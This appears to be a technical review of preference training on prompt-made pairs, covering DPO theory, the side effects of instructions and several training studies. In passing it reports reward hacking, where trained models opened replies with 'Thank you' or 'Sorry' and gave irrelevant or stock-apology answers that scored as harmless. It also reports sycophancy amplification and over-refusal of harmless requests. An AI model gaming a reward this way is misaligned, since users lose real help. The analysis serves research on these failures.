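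All four configurations attach the same prompt to both responses, as DPO's derivation requires. DPO expresses the reward as β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x), where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. When both responses share a prompt, the two β log Z(x) terms cancel. If each response kept the prompt that produced it, the terms generally would not cancel, and calculating either one requires summing over every possible response. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) face this problem in *Relative Preference Optimization* because they compare answers to different but related questions. They drop the difference between the terms and give more weight to pairs with similar prompts, for which they expect it to be small. Butcher avoids the problem by substituting the bare prompt.

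### Why the formula gives a direction and not a forecast

Won and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with a fixed list of possible responses. They chose a target distribution, worked out which rejected responses should lead to it, and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, which converged to the target. Language models differ greatly from this setting, and several of the assumptions fail for them.

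The formula requires a model that can assign any probability to any response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that the equivalence between rewards and optimal models holds for "tabular" models, which have a separate adjustable number for every response. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can express only some of the possible rewards. The theorem about SPIN similarly requires that the network can represent the target distribution and that training reaches the global minimum of the loss. Kim and colleagues say that in practice DPO often falls short of its optimum because of limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation.

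Training usually stops too early for the formula to hold. The logarithm of p(y)/q(y) is a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. If the styled prompt adds 0.1 per token, the total for a 300-token answer is 30. But a pair's weight in DPO's updates falls as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. When the gap in DPO's reward reaches 5, the weight is only 0.7% of its maximum. If the correct gap is 30, the updates almost stop when the model is only a sixth of the way there. This is fortunate, because a model that reached the full gap would produce texts that are extreme even compared with typical responses to the styled prompt.

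With finite data, though, a model can become too confident. In the example with formality and length, a short formal answer should beat a long informal one with a probability of 95.6%, and no pair justifies more confidence than that. But the training set contains only one pair per query, with one fixed label. A network that memorises the pair can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain, and nothing in the data corrects it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that pairs with large reward gaps need a larger β to avoid overfitting. Pairs from opposed prompts tend to have large gaps, which is why they are used.

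One alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with one that has a fixed target. As Yin and colleagues write it, the loss is the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. Going beyond the target raises the loss, so the model stays close to the reference model even if all the labels agree. This limits how far the features move, but it doesn't separate the intended features from the side effects.

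The formula also assumes that the pairs cover the possible responses, as Won and colleagues acknowledge. The 1,000 pairs in Butcher's experiments cover almost none of them. How the model treats the rest depends on how it generalises, which the formula doesn't account for. The model may learn a feature that is easy to represent, such as length, sooner than a subtle one, such as fairness, and apply it to queries outside the training set.

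DPO also doesn't necessarily make the chosen responses more likely. *From r to Q* (2024) shows why their likelihood shouldn't rise when the reference model has already trained on them. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it can't be positive. The same reasoning applies to the discouraging configuration, where the chosen responses are the reference model's own answers to the bare query, so their average log-probability has to fall. The probability moves to answers that hardly ever occur in the unwanted style, and these may be unusual in other ways too.

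Features that are more common among the chosen responses will still tend to become more common in the model's answers. A smaller β allows a larger change, and the features can become more common than they are in responses to the styled prompt. The 99.95% figure describes what the loss pushes the model toward and shouldn't be read as a prediction for any real training run.

### When a reward model comes in between

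In theory, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning gives the same result. Kim and colleagues set out the two steps. The best reward model reproduces the preference probabilities exactly. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β then produces a model whose probabilities are proportional to q(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Substituting log(p/q) for r gives the same formula as before.

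The two methods differ in practice because the reward model learns log(p/q) without using β, which enters only during reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore train one reward model, run reinforcement learning at several values of β, and check the side effects each time. DPO needs a full training run on the pairs for each β.

Reinforcement learning also generates new responses during training, which the reward model has to score. As the trained model moves away from both p and q, more of these responses will be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. An error that didn't matter for the original pairs, such as giving extra credit for every additional sign of formality, can then steer training. DPO with a fixed set of pairs never scores new responses, although the model it trains still has to generalise to them when people use it.

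RLCD, with its two opposed prompts, works this way. Yang and colleagues wrote that it was "highly capable at amplifying the contrast in prompts", as we would expect from the formula. Their data on length also illustrate the difference between learning from a contrast and imitating a prompt. On queries that called for help or advice, the untrained model's answers averaged 79 tokens. A larger model then wrote the training answers for two other models. The one trained to imitate only the answers to the "helpful" prompt averaged 38 tokens, while the one trained with RLCD, which contrasts those answers with answers to the unwanted prompt, averaged 108.

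Yang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may be more helpful and that RLCD was better at learning this. Another explanation is possible because the contrastive formula depends on p₊/p₋. If the "unhelpful" prompt produced shorter answers than the "helpful" one, length would have counted as evidence for the helpful prompt, whether or not longer answers were more helpful. Both explanations could be true, and the averages aren't enough to distinguish them.

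### How clean pairs can still change other features

In all the cases so far, the contamination came from the pairs, because the styled prompt changed the length and the labels rewarded that change. A side feature can also change when the reward depends only on the intended attribute, as long as the two are correlated in the model's own answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any feature. Let g(y) be the feature, for instance 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one. After training on a reward r, the average of g changes by

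Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where both the covariance and the average are over the answers that the model gave before training. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of DPO's β; the formula here uses DPO's.) When the change is small, it is approximately

Cov(g, r)/β.

Suppose 30% of the model's bare answers are formal, and 60% of the formal answers are short, compared with 20% of the rest. Overall, 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of answers are short. Training then gives a reward of 1 to formal answers and 0 to all others, regardless of length. The covariance between shortness and this reward is 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.084. At β = 1, the approximation predicts a rise of 8.4 points in the share of short answers, to 40.4%, and the exact figure is 41.5%. At β = 0.1, practically every answer is formal and 60% are short.

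The approximation fails at that strength, since it would put the share above 100%. The true share can't rise above 60%, because the reward treats all formal answers alike. Training therefore makes formal answers more common without changing the mix of long and short among them. Contamination through the pairs, by contrast, has no such ceiling and took short answers to 99.95%.

The ceiling applies only if the attribute is yes-or-no. If the reward rises with the degree of formality, strong training favours the most formal answers, so the effect on length depends on how long those answers are. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as training gets stronger. They also show that a yes-or-no feature moves in proportion to p₁p₀, the share of answers that have it times the share that don't, so a model that rarely agrees with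 false claims before training has little sycophancy to amplify. In their experiments with several models and datasets, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the model's behaviour drifted in every setup they considered.

This kind of contamination doesn't require any training. If a developer samples eight answers to each query and shows the user a formal one whenever there is one, 94% of the answers shown will be formal and 58% will be short. Human labellers who cared only about formality and judged it perfectly would produce the same shift in length, so it would be unfair to count that shift against prompt-made pairs in a comparison with human labels.

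It also means that cleaning the pairs solves only part of the problem. If the developer matches every pair for length, so that both responses are short or both are long, the pairs contain no evidence about length, and the simplest reward that fits them depends on formality alone. Matching removes the contamination that came through the pairs, but training on that reward still raises the share of short answers from 32% to as much as 60%, because the correlation between formality and length is in the model, not the data.

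Matching within each pair matters. A developer might sample the two responses independently and check only that short answers are equally common on both sides. Suppose the styled prompt makes every answer formal and leaves 32% of them short, as before. At β = 1, the density-ratio formula reproduces the styled answers, so the share of short answers stays at 32% and there is no contamination. But at β = 0.1, short answers almost disappear. The bare prompt already produced short formal answers fairly often, so a long formal answer is better evidence of the styled prompt than a short one, and training amplifies that difference too.

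A developer can also change the reward instead of the pairs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops a feature from becoming more common, which is a penalty on answers that have that feature. In the example, once every answer is formal, a penalty of 1.16β on each short answer brings their share back from 60% to 32%. The developer has to know which feature to penalise and be able to measure it.

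## What else changes in a response when the prompt changes?

Preference training can amplify even a small side effect, so it matters how many side effects an ordinary instruction has. Researchers can measure this without training anything. They give a model an instruction and check whether its responses also change in ways the instruction didn't mention.

### Asking for harder text and getting formal text

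Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and scored each text on four attributes before and after the rewrite. They chose attributes that a formula can compute, so that a judge's mistakes couldn't be confused with the model's. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 over the range found in most of their source texts.

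| Attribute | How they measured it | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading difficulty | School grade level: 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | A score that rises with nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Vocabulary diversity | Average length of a stretch of text before words repeat too often | 44.8 | 128.5 |
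| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

Every text is a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space". The source text is at z₀, the user asks for z\*, and the rewrite lands at ẑ. Chang and colleagues split the steering error, which is the distance from ẑ to z\*, into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance from z₀ to z\*. Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance from z₀ to ẑ.

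For example, take a text that scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality. The user asks for a reading difficulty of 0.7, and the rewrite scores 0.6 on both attributes. It fell 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. It moved 0.42 in total, of which 0.3 was sideways, so orthogonality is 0.71. (Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the change requested and the change delivered.)

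The main test used 64 source texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses, with 32 requests for each. Every request named three attributes to change and left the fourth alone. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a median orthogonality of 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested change and the actual one.

That figure overstates the amount of unrequested change. If the model makes three requested changes in the wrong proportions, the error also counts as orthogonal. A simpler test avoids this problem. Chang and colleagues looked at how Llama-3.3-70B responded to requests to change reading difficulty that didn't mention formality. Most of the arrows in their plot of how the texts moved ran from informal and easy towards formal and hard, so when the model was asked for harder text, it also made the text more formal.

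The reading-level formula uses the length of words and sentences, while the formality formula uses parts of speech, so a writer can raise either score without raising the other. This is difficult for models. The researchers asked a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make a chatty story more formal and easier to read. It changed "x from high school" to "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". The rewrite was more formal, but its longer words alone raised the reading level by about seven grades.

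Requests that named both attributes show the same pattern. Llama-3.3-70B's median steering error was 0.404 when the prompt asked for both to move in the same direction, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535 when it asked for opposite directions, such as harder and less formal. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study also did worse when the directions were opposite.

This fits the prediction from survey experiments that the side effects of an instruction will be qualities that usually accompany the requested one. But in another analysis, Chang and colleagues used many rewrites by the 8B model to compare the correlations between attributes in the source texts with those in the changes that neither the source nor the instruction explains. Many of the correlations switched sign. The analysis was small, but it suggests that a developer can't work out an instruction's side effects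 just by thinking about which qualities go together in ordinary writing, because some of them seem to come from the model.

The formulas also only roughly measure what readers notice. When a language model compared the same texts, it agreed with the formulas 84% of the time on which was longer, but only 73% of the time on which was more formal. One slangy rewrite scored almost three grades harder than its source because fillers such as "like" made the sentences longer, though few readers would call it harder. None of the four formulas can detect other side effects, such as a lost caveat or a colder tone.

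### Telling the model to change nothing else

Chang and colleagues tried to prevent side effects by telling the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward. The conditions were favourable, because the model had the original text to work from. With Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction reduced side effects slightly, but orthogonality stayed high.

The warning also seems to have kept the model from making enough of the intended change. When the researchers removed the warning and added specific editing tips, such as combining short sentences, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444.

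Sampling worked better than rewording. The researchers had the 8B model write several rewrites and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the median error was 0.404, lower than any model achieved with one attempt, including GPT-4.1 at 0.429. The model can therefore produce cleaner responses, but it rarely does. Finding them takes many attempts, since doubling the number never reduced the median error by more than 0.031. It also requires a way to measure every attribute that should stay fixed.

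They also trained the 8B model by reinforcement learning to minimise steering error, using only reading difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The starting value was misleadingly low because, before training, the model copied the source text in 13% of cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects. A developer who finds few side effects should therefore check that the instruction had its intended effect.

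Most prompt-made pairs come from harder conditions than these, since the model writing the styled answer can't see the ordinary one.

### Are instructions blunter than other tools?

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it while it writes, a technique called activation steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that this was no more precise than an instruction. The researchers compared 23 methods, including two that only changed the prompt, for making two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model bring a given concept into their answers. They repeated this for up to 500 concepts.

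Researchers compared activation steering with prompting on two models and tracked eleven side effects: changes in relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, adherence to formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training), and refusals of harmless requests. On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting method also did more damage on average across the eleven measures.

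The result depends little on how much weight each measure gets. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and the prompting method kept its rank in more than 99.8% of them. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, it did so in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Prompting was therefore the best compromise available, though it still had side effects.

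The size of those side effects depended heavily on the prompt's wording. One method used a prompt that another language model had written for each concept. The other used a fixed sentence telling the model that it must include content related to the concept "even if it is not related to the question". GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 2 for each quality. The table gives the change from the unprompted model in a test with 50 concepts. The last column averages the results for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

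| Model and prompt | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 2B, fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 9B, written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 9B, fixed sentence | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.70 |

Part of the drop in relevance follows directly from the instructions and isn't a side effect, since both methods required the model to mention the concept even where it didn't belong. But on the smaller model, the fixed sentence got less of the concept into the answers than the other method did, and it reduced relevance almost three times as much. By choosing the wording well, a developer can therefore reduce side effects, at least those that someone measures.

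### Length

Asking for better work can make a response much longer. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed legal documents of known quality to test two grading methods. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle. The system prompt set a single level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 documents per task at each level.

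None of the six dimensions mentions length, but in all 30 tasks excellent documents were longer on average than good ones, and good ones were longer than intermediate ones. By the median ratio across tasks, excellent documents were 1.38 times as long as good ones and 1.99 times as long as intermediate ones, and good documents were 1.41 times as long as intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the pairs that practising lawyers compared, the higher-level document was longer.

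The difference in quality was much less reliable. The lawyers preferred the document from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, preferred excellent to good in 69 out of 100 comparisons, and good to intermediate in 67. The prompt therefore changed length, which it didn't mention, more consistently than it changed perceived quality. If a developer turned these documents into preference pairs, always choosing the longer one would reproduce almost every label.

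Some of the extra length may be part of the quality, because a lawyer can't cover more of the relevant points without using more words. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues took pairs that lawyers had already judged, kept the excellent document, and generated a new version of the weaker one. The new version was longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,100, the target for the new version was 1,900.

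Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons. They preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time when it was the shorter one, down from 70.3% when it was the longer one. Let L be the advantage from being longer and Q the advantage from everything else, and assume that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts. Then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. By this estimate, about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage came from their length.

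This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share left over after accounting for length. The longer version might contain useful analysis that the original lacked, or the model might have made it worse by padding it. Oddly, the lawyers' preference for the higher level didn't clearly grow with the gap in length. They preferred it in 64% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 66% of those with the largest.

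A prompt can also change the length of a response when it gives only background information. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 530 people and put details about each user, such as age, gender and employment, in the system prompt. For some users, they added a profile that another model had written from the user's earlier conversations and stated preferences. First replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 from the same family of models without the details.

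Some of that difference may have other causes, since part of the group with user details got a larger model and some profiles may have recorded a taste for short answers. The odds that a person would choose the reply written with their details as the best were 0.80 times the odds for the generic reply. Across the experiment, every extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. A reply 44 characters shorter should therefore have about 0.82 times the odds, so length alone could explain nearly all of the penalty.

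### What a request for brevity does to accuracy

When a developer asks for shorter answers, the answers may also become more or less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on factual questions, some of which came from satirical articles and online jokes. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The right response was to point out that the story wasn't true. A wrong one named Italy and supplied details of a secret agreement.

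System prompts that asked for brief answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The researchers used several wordings of both the brief and the neutral prompt, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. They suggest that brief answers leave no room for the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. That seems plausible, since a model can name a country in one word but needs at least a sentence to explain that the premise is false.

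Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that limiting response length can make large models more accurate. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. On these problems, a limit of 50 words for mathematics or 10 for reading comprehension raised the accuracy of large models by 26.3 percentage points and lowered that of small models by 3.1. Hakim attributes the large models' errors to writing too much and introducing mistakes along the way.

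This gain is hard to interpret because Hakim selected problems on which large models did unusually badly. Part of that bad result was luck, so their scores would probably improve under any new prompt. Hakim didn't test a neutral rewording of the prompt, which would have shown how much of the 26.3 points came from brevity. Brevity also didn't help on every kind of problem. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap in favour of small models grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

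The two studies used different questions, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a concise answer can be right where an ordinary one is wrong, or the reverse, depending on the query. In a pair made by changing the prompt, the concise answer gets the "chosen" label whichever answer is correct.

### Tone

Changing the tone of a text can change its facts. In an experiment described in *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited doctors' messages to patients to make the messages more empathetic. When the original message was under 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. The paper's explanation is that the models treated a short message as incomplete and tried to fill in what was missing.

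Many of the added facts had no good basis. For every model except Gemini, factual precision (the share of facts in the edited text that were well grounded) was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for short messages than for long ones. Mistral had the largest gap, with 0.65 for short messages and 0.88 for long ones. A developer who paired the edited messages with the originals to teach warmth would also mark invented medical details as preferred.

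The side effect nearly disappeared when the doctor's message was over 600 characters, with the edited version containing about as many facts as the original. Gemini-2.5-Flash's precision also stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length. So the same request can have almost no side effect for one query and a large one for another, and a developer who checks only long examples will miss the problem.

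The tone of a prompt can also change the response, even when the prompt contains no instruction about style. Le Jeune and colleagues gave models false or controversial claims, introduced with phrases such as "Could it be true that" or "I firmly believe that". In 10 of the 17 models, a more confident tone significantly reduced how accurately they rejected the claims, by up to 15%. If the prompt for the chosen responses is worded more confidently than the bare query, those responses may therefore agree with the user more often, whatever the instruction asks for.

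Hedging can change when a prompt asks for several things at once. Two of the six dimensions in the *JudgmentBench* prompt were willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity, and both changed along with depth and completeness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real legal work is more mixed, and that their prompts may have left stylistic cues that a reader could recognise without following the argument. A developer who asks for a "better" answer changes hedging and thoroughness at the same time, and can't tell from the pairs which of them made the answer better.

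Instructions to be polite or ethical could have similar side effects. People who write about ethics tend to qualify their claims and warn about consequences, so a model told to "be ethical" might do the same when it recommends a restaurant. This is a guess based on how formality changed along with reading difficulty. A developer would need to count hedges and apologies under both prompts to confirm it.

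### Refusal

When a styled prompt makes a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, the content, length and tone of the response all change. This is easy to miss in averages. Suppose an instruction raises the refusal rate on harmless queries from 1% to 4%, and each refusal replaces a 200-word answer with 30 words. Average length falls by only about five words, but in 1,000 pairs, roughly 40 of the chosen responses would be refusals, compared with 10 of the rejected ones.

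A method's other side effects are a poor guide to whether it causes false refusals. In a comparison of steering methods, Yang and colleagues gave models 20 harmless requests for each of 50 concepts and counted refusals. They then ranked the methods by the damage they did on each measure. The ranking by false refusals had a weak or negative correlation with most of the others. Most of these methods weren't prompts, but the result probably applies to prompts too, in which case a developer who has checked that an instruction leaves fluency and knowledge intact still knows little about its effect on refusals.

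Ordinary requests about style seem to cause very few refusals. Chang and colleagues discarded refusals, along with rewrites that looped or had nothing to do with the source, and in their main results this removed at most 6 of the 2,048 responses in any test, or 0.29%. They reported two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, separately because these often refused or broke off, so the rate depends on the model as well as the instruction.

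Safety and fairness instructions are more likely to cause refusals than instructions like "Make it longer," because they give the model a reason to decline. A model told to "Give a harmless response" may refuse a question about killing a computer process or a weed, and so may a model given a persona with strong scruples. The low refusal rate for requests about length and formality is therefore weak evidence that refusals will be rare in pairs meant to teach harmlessness.

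Instructions can also make a model too willing to answer. When instructions to be brief led models to accept the premise of a satirical story, they answered when they should have objected. Counting refusals alone wouldn't detect this, because a model can either accept the premise or object to it without refusing.

### Do newer models have smaller side effects?

Larger and newer models are better at making a requested change by the right amount, but they aren't much better at leaving the rest of the response unchanged. In Chang and colleagues' tests, moving from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama 3.1 reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Orthogonality, which measures unrequested changes, dropped only slightly in the Llama family, and the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed similar trends. The newest models tested date from spring 2025, so the result may not hold for models from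 late 2026.

The results for Gemma 2 are mixed. With a prompt written for the concept, the 9B model expressed the concept more strongly than the 2B model and lost about a third as much relevance. Its relevance and fluency each fell by only about 2% of the scale, which is the best evidence here that a prompt can change one quality fairly narrowly. With the fixed sentence, however, the 9B model lost more relevance than the 2B model because it followed the badly worded instruction more faithfully.

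The legal documents came from a newer model than any of these, and their length still followed the requested quality almost perfectly. A weak model follows instructions erratically, so its side effects vary from query to query and partly cancel out across preference pairs. A strong model may cause fewer side effects, but those that remain could appear in nearly every pair, always on the same side.

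## What happened when models were trained on these pairs?

Three studies trained models on prompt-made pairs. Butcher used DPO to change how a small chat model summarises articles and answers questions. Yang and colleagues, who introduced RLCD, trained reward models on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to make a raw language model more harmless, more helpful and better at outlining stories. Maiya and colleagues used DPO as the first step in training three chat models to adopt eleven personas, from loving to sarcastic. In most tests the models learned the behaviour requested in the prompts. The researchers looked much less closely at what else changed, although their results and sample answers contain some evidence about it.

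### Did the models learn what the prompts asked for?

Butcher's clearest success was the summariser that leaves out names. The base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is a 7-billion-parameter chat model and was trained for two passes over 1,000 samples. On 1,000 news articles, the base model mentioned an average of 4.37 names per summary. Telling it to censor names and locations reduced this to 1.25. After training in the encouraging configuration, the model averaged 0.20 with no instruction in the prompt. Training therefore reduced names more than the prompt used to produce its data, as the density-ratio formula predicts.

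The contrastive version did worse, at 0.60. Its rejected summaries came from a prompt that required full names, but this requirement changed them very little, which would explain a tie but not a worse result. The difference may be due to variation between training runs, as the paper reports only one result for each version.

Training also worked better than prompting in a test for invented facts. Butcher used a detection model from Vectara to check whether each output was consistent with its source. The share that passed was 92.4% for the base model, 93.2% when the prompt asked for truthful answers, and 96.0% after contrastive training.

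Yang and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model without chat training, and used about 40,000 conversations for each task. Either LLaMA-7B or the larger LLaMA-30B generated the training pairs. They compared their method mainly with AI-feedback labelling and context distillation. In each test, people compared 200 pairs of whole answers on a scale where the two methods' scores add up to 9 and 4.5 is a tie.

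When the 7B model generated the data, RLCD scored 5.62 against AI feedback on harmlessness, 5.88 on helpfulness and 5.97 on story outlines. With data from the 30B model, RLCD's scores dropped to 4.71, 4.51 and 4.76, and GPT-4, judging 1,000 examples per test, preferred the AI-feedback outlines 64.1% of the time. Much of RLCD's lead at 7B therefore came from the 7B model being a weak judge, so a developer with a good judge has less to gain from labelling responses by their prompts.

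RLCD's lead depended on having two different prompts. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used RLCD's favourable prompt to generate both responses for the AI-feedback method, then had the judge label them. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's answers about as often as before, 81.2% of the time on harmlessness and 89.9% on helpfulness.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, added a score to this method. A model writes one response under a favourable prompt p₊ and one under an unfavourable prompt p₋. For a query x and responses a₁ and a₂, the same model then computes

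R = log[π(a₁ | p₊, x) / π(a₁ | p₋, x)] − log[π(a₂ | p₊, x) / π(a₂ | p₋, x)].

R is the gap in reward implied by labels from two opposed prompts. It measures how much more strongly a₁ indicates the favourable prompt than a₂ does. Liu and colleagues added a capped version of R to the DPO loss as a margin, so training pushes the responses further apart when R is large. R can't distinguish the intended attribute from side effects, because both are evidence of which prompt was used.

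On safety questions, GPT-4 preferred their trained Llama 2 model to an RLCD version in 43% of comparisons and the RLCD version in 25%. The trained model also beat the untrained model with the favourable prompt, by 47% to 18%, so training again improved on prompting alone.

To test the personas, Maiya and colleagues had an unmodified chat model answer a question in its usual manner, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more". A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from this second answer. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the three models after preference training. It rose to between 0.86 and 0.95 after a second stage, in which each model wrote descriptions of itself and conversations with itself in character, then trained on them. Guessing among the eleven personas would score about 0.09.

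### A case where training backfired

In Butcher's experiment on social bias, the model did better when it followed an instruction but worse after training on the responses that instruction produced. The wanted style described an unbiased AI whose answers should be "helpful, ethical, fair, and positive", and the unwanted style called for subtly biased answers. The queries came from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and tasks. Butcher measured bias with BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, and general ability with HellaSwag, which tests whether it can choose the most sensible ending to a short passage. Higher scores are better on both.

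| Model | BBQ, bare prompt | BBQ, "unbiased" prompt | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 61.7% | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Imitation of the "unbiased" answers | 57.5% | 54.3% | 79.8% |
| DPO, encouraging | 59.4% | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| DPO, discouraging | 66.9% | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| DPO, contrastive | 66.7% | 68.3% | 82.0% |

Instructing the base model to be unbiased raised its BBQ score by 5.3 points. Training it towards the answers it gave under that instruction lowered the score by 2.3 points and cut its HellaSwag score by 20 points. Butcher suggests that the instruction was too abstract for the model to follow. However, the base model followed it well enough to score 67.0% on BBQ, as high as any of the trained models scored without a prompt.

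A side effect of the instructions would explain the numbers better. Most OpenOrca questions have little to do with social groups, so most answers had no bias for the instruction to remove. The chosen answers could differ from the bare ones only in other ways, such as a more positive tone or an added remark about fairness. If the request for bias had some of the same side effects, perhaps because it also made the model write about prejudice, encouraging training would amplify them and discouraging training would suppress them. Contrastive training would leave them unchanged because they appear in both the chosen and the rejected answers. HellaSwag scores changed in this pattern, by −20.4, +2.4 and +0.2 points respectively.

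The imitation result supports the same explanation. That model was trained only on the chosen answers and lost only 2 points on HellaSwag, so those answers by themselves can't have caused most of the damage. But the explanation is still a guess, because DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and that failure might produce a similar collapse. Comparing the wording of the chosen and rejected answers would have been a simple way to test the explanation.

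A developer who tested the model only on BBQ would have seen a drop of 2.3 points and might have attributed it to chance. The HellaSwag results showed a much more serious change in the model.

### Polite openings and irrelevant answers

Some of RLCD's early prompts for harmless responses also mentioned politeness. In the appendix, Yang and colleagues report that the model "swiftly discovers" that starting most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry" is an easy way to get a higher reward. They removed many of the references to politeness, partly to make the comparison with AI feedback fairer.

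An apology gets so much credit because it is strong evidence that the response came from the polite prompt. Yang and colleagues note that such openings make responses more harmless in a trivial sense, so these openings would have looked like progress on a harmlessness score.

The failure was worse when the prompts covered only harmlessness. In the main experiment, three of the sixteen favourable prompts also asked for a helpful response, and others asked for a thoughtful or correct one. In the narrower experiment, the prompts asked only for a response that was harmless, non-toxic, ethical or inoffensive, or for the opposite. The trained model then often gave answers unrelated to the conversation, which is a safe way to respond to someone who has been writing offensive messages.

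GPT-4's ratings hardly changed. It judged the narrower model less harmful than the untrained model in 80.8% of comparisons, compared with 82.8% for the main version. Against context distillation, the figures were 69.1% and 69.7%. GPT-4 was judging harm, and irrelevant answers do well on that measure.

Labels from a judge can lead to the same result. When Yang and colleagues gave the 30B judge worked examples about harmlessness, the model trained on its labels ended up giving one stock reply, that it was sorry and wasn't sure how to help, even to a person who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. GPT-4 rated this model as less harmful than RLCD's in 57.9% of comparisons. The problem in both cases was that the training target left out usefulness.

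Even with the broader prompts, RLCD made the smaller model's replies more repetitive. The researchers took 10,000 words from the model's answers to the harmlessness prompts, using at most the first 20 words of each, and measured the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. It was 66.4% for RLCD, compared with 94.7% for the untrained model and 96.7% for AI feedback. They attribute the repetition to refusals, which they say were often correct. They didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests, so we can't tell whether it had learned to refuse too much. When the 30B model wrote the pairs, the share of distinct sequences rose to 91.2%.

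### Longer and shorter answers

Length is a side effect that anyone can measure, and it could account for part of several results.

In the experiment on invented facts, Butcher's wanted style was "Answer concisely only using the context", and the unwanted style told the model to add information. Both instructions make the chosen answer shorter than the rejected one. Contrastive training, which combines the two effects, produced the best result. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with eight claims is then fully consistent with its source 92.3% of the time, and one with four claims 96.1%. Halving the number of claims would therefore produce the whole improvement Butcher found, without making any single claim more reliable.

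Shorter summaries may also contain fewer names. Length alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 4.37 names to 0.20, since the summaries would have to be about a twentieth as long, but it could have contributed. Butcher didn't report the length of the answers in any experiment.

For RLCD, the relevant numbers are available. The table shows the results on queries that asked for help or advice.

| Model that wrote the pairs | Rival method | RLCD's length, tokens | Rival's length, tokens | Raters' score for RLCD (4.5 is a tie) | GPT-4 preferred RLCD |
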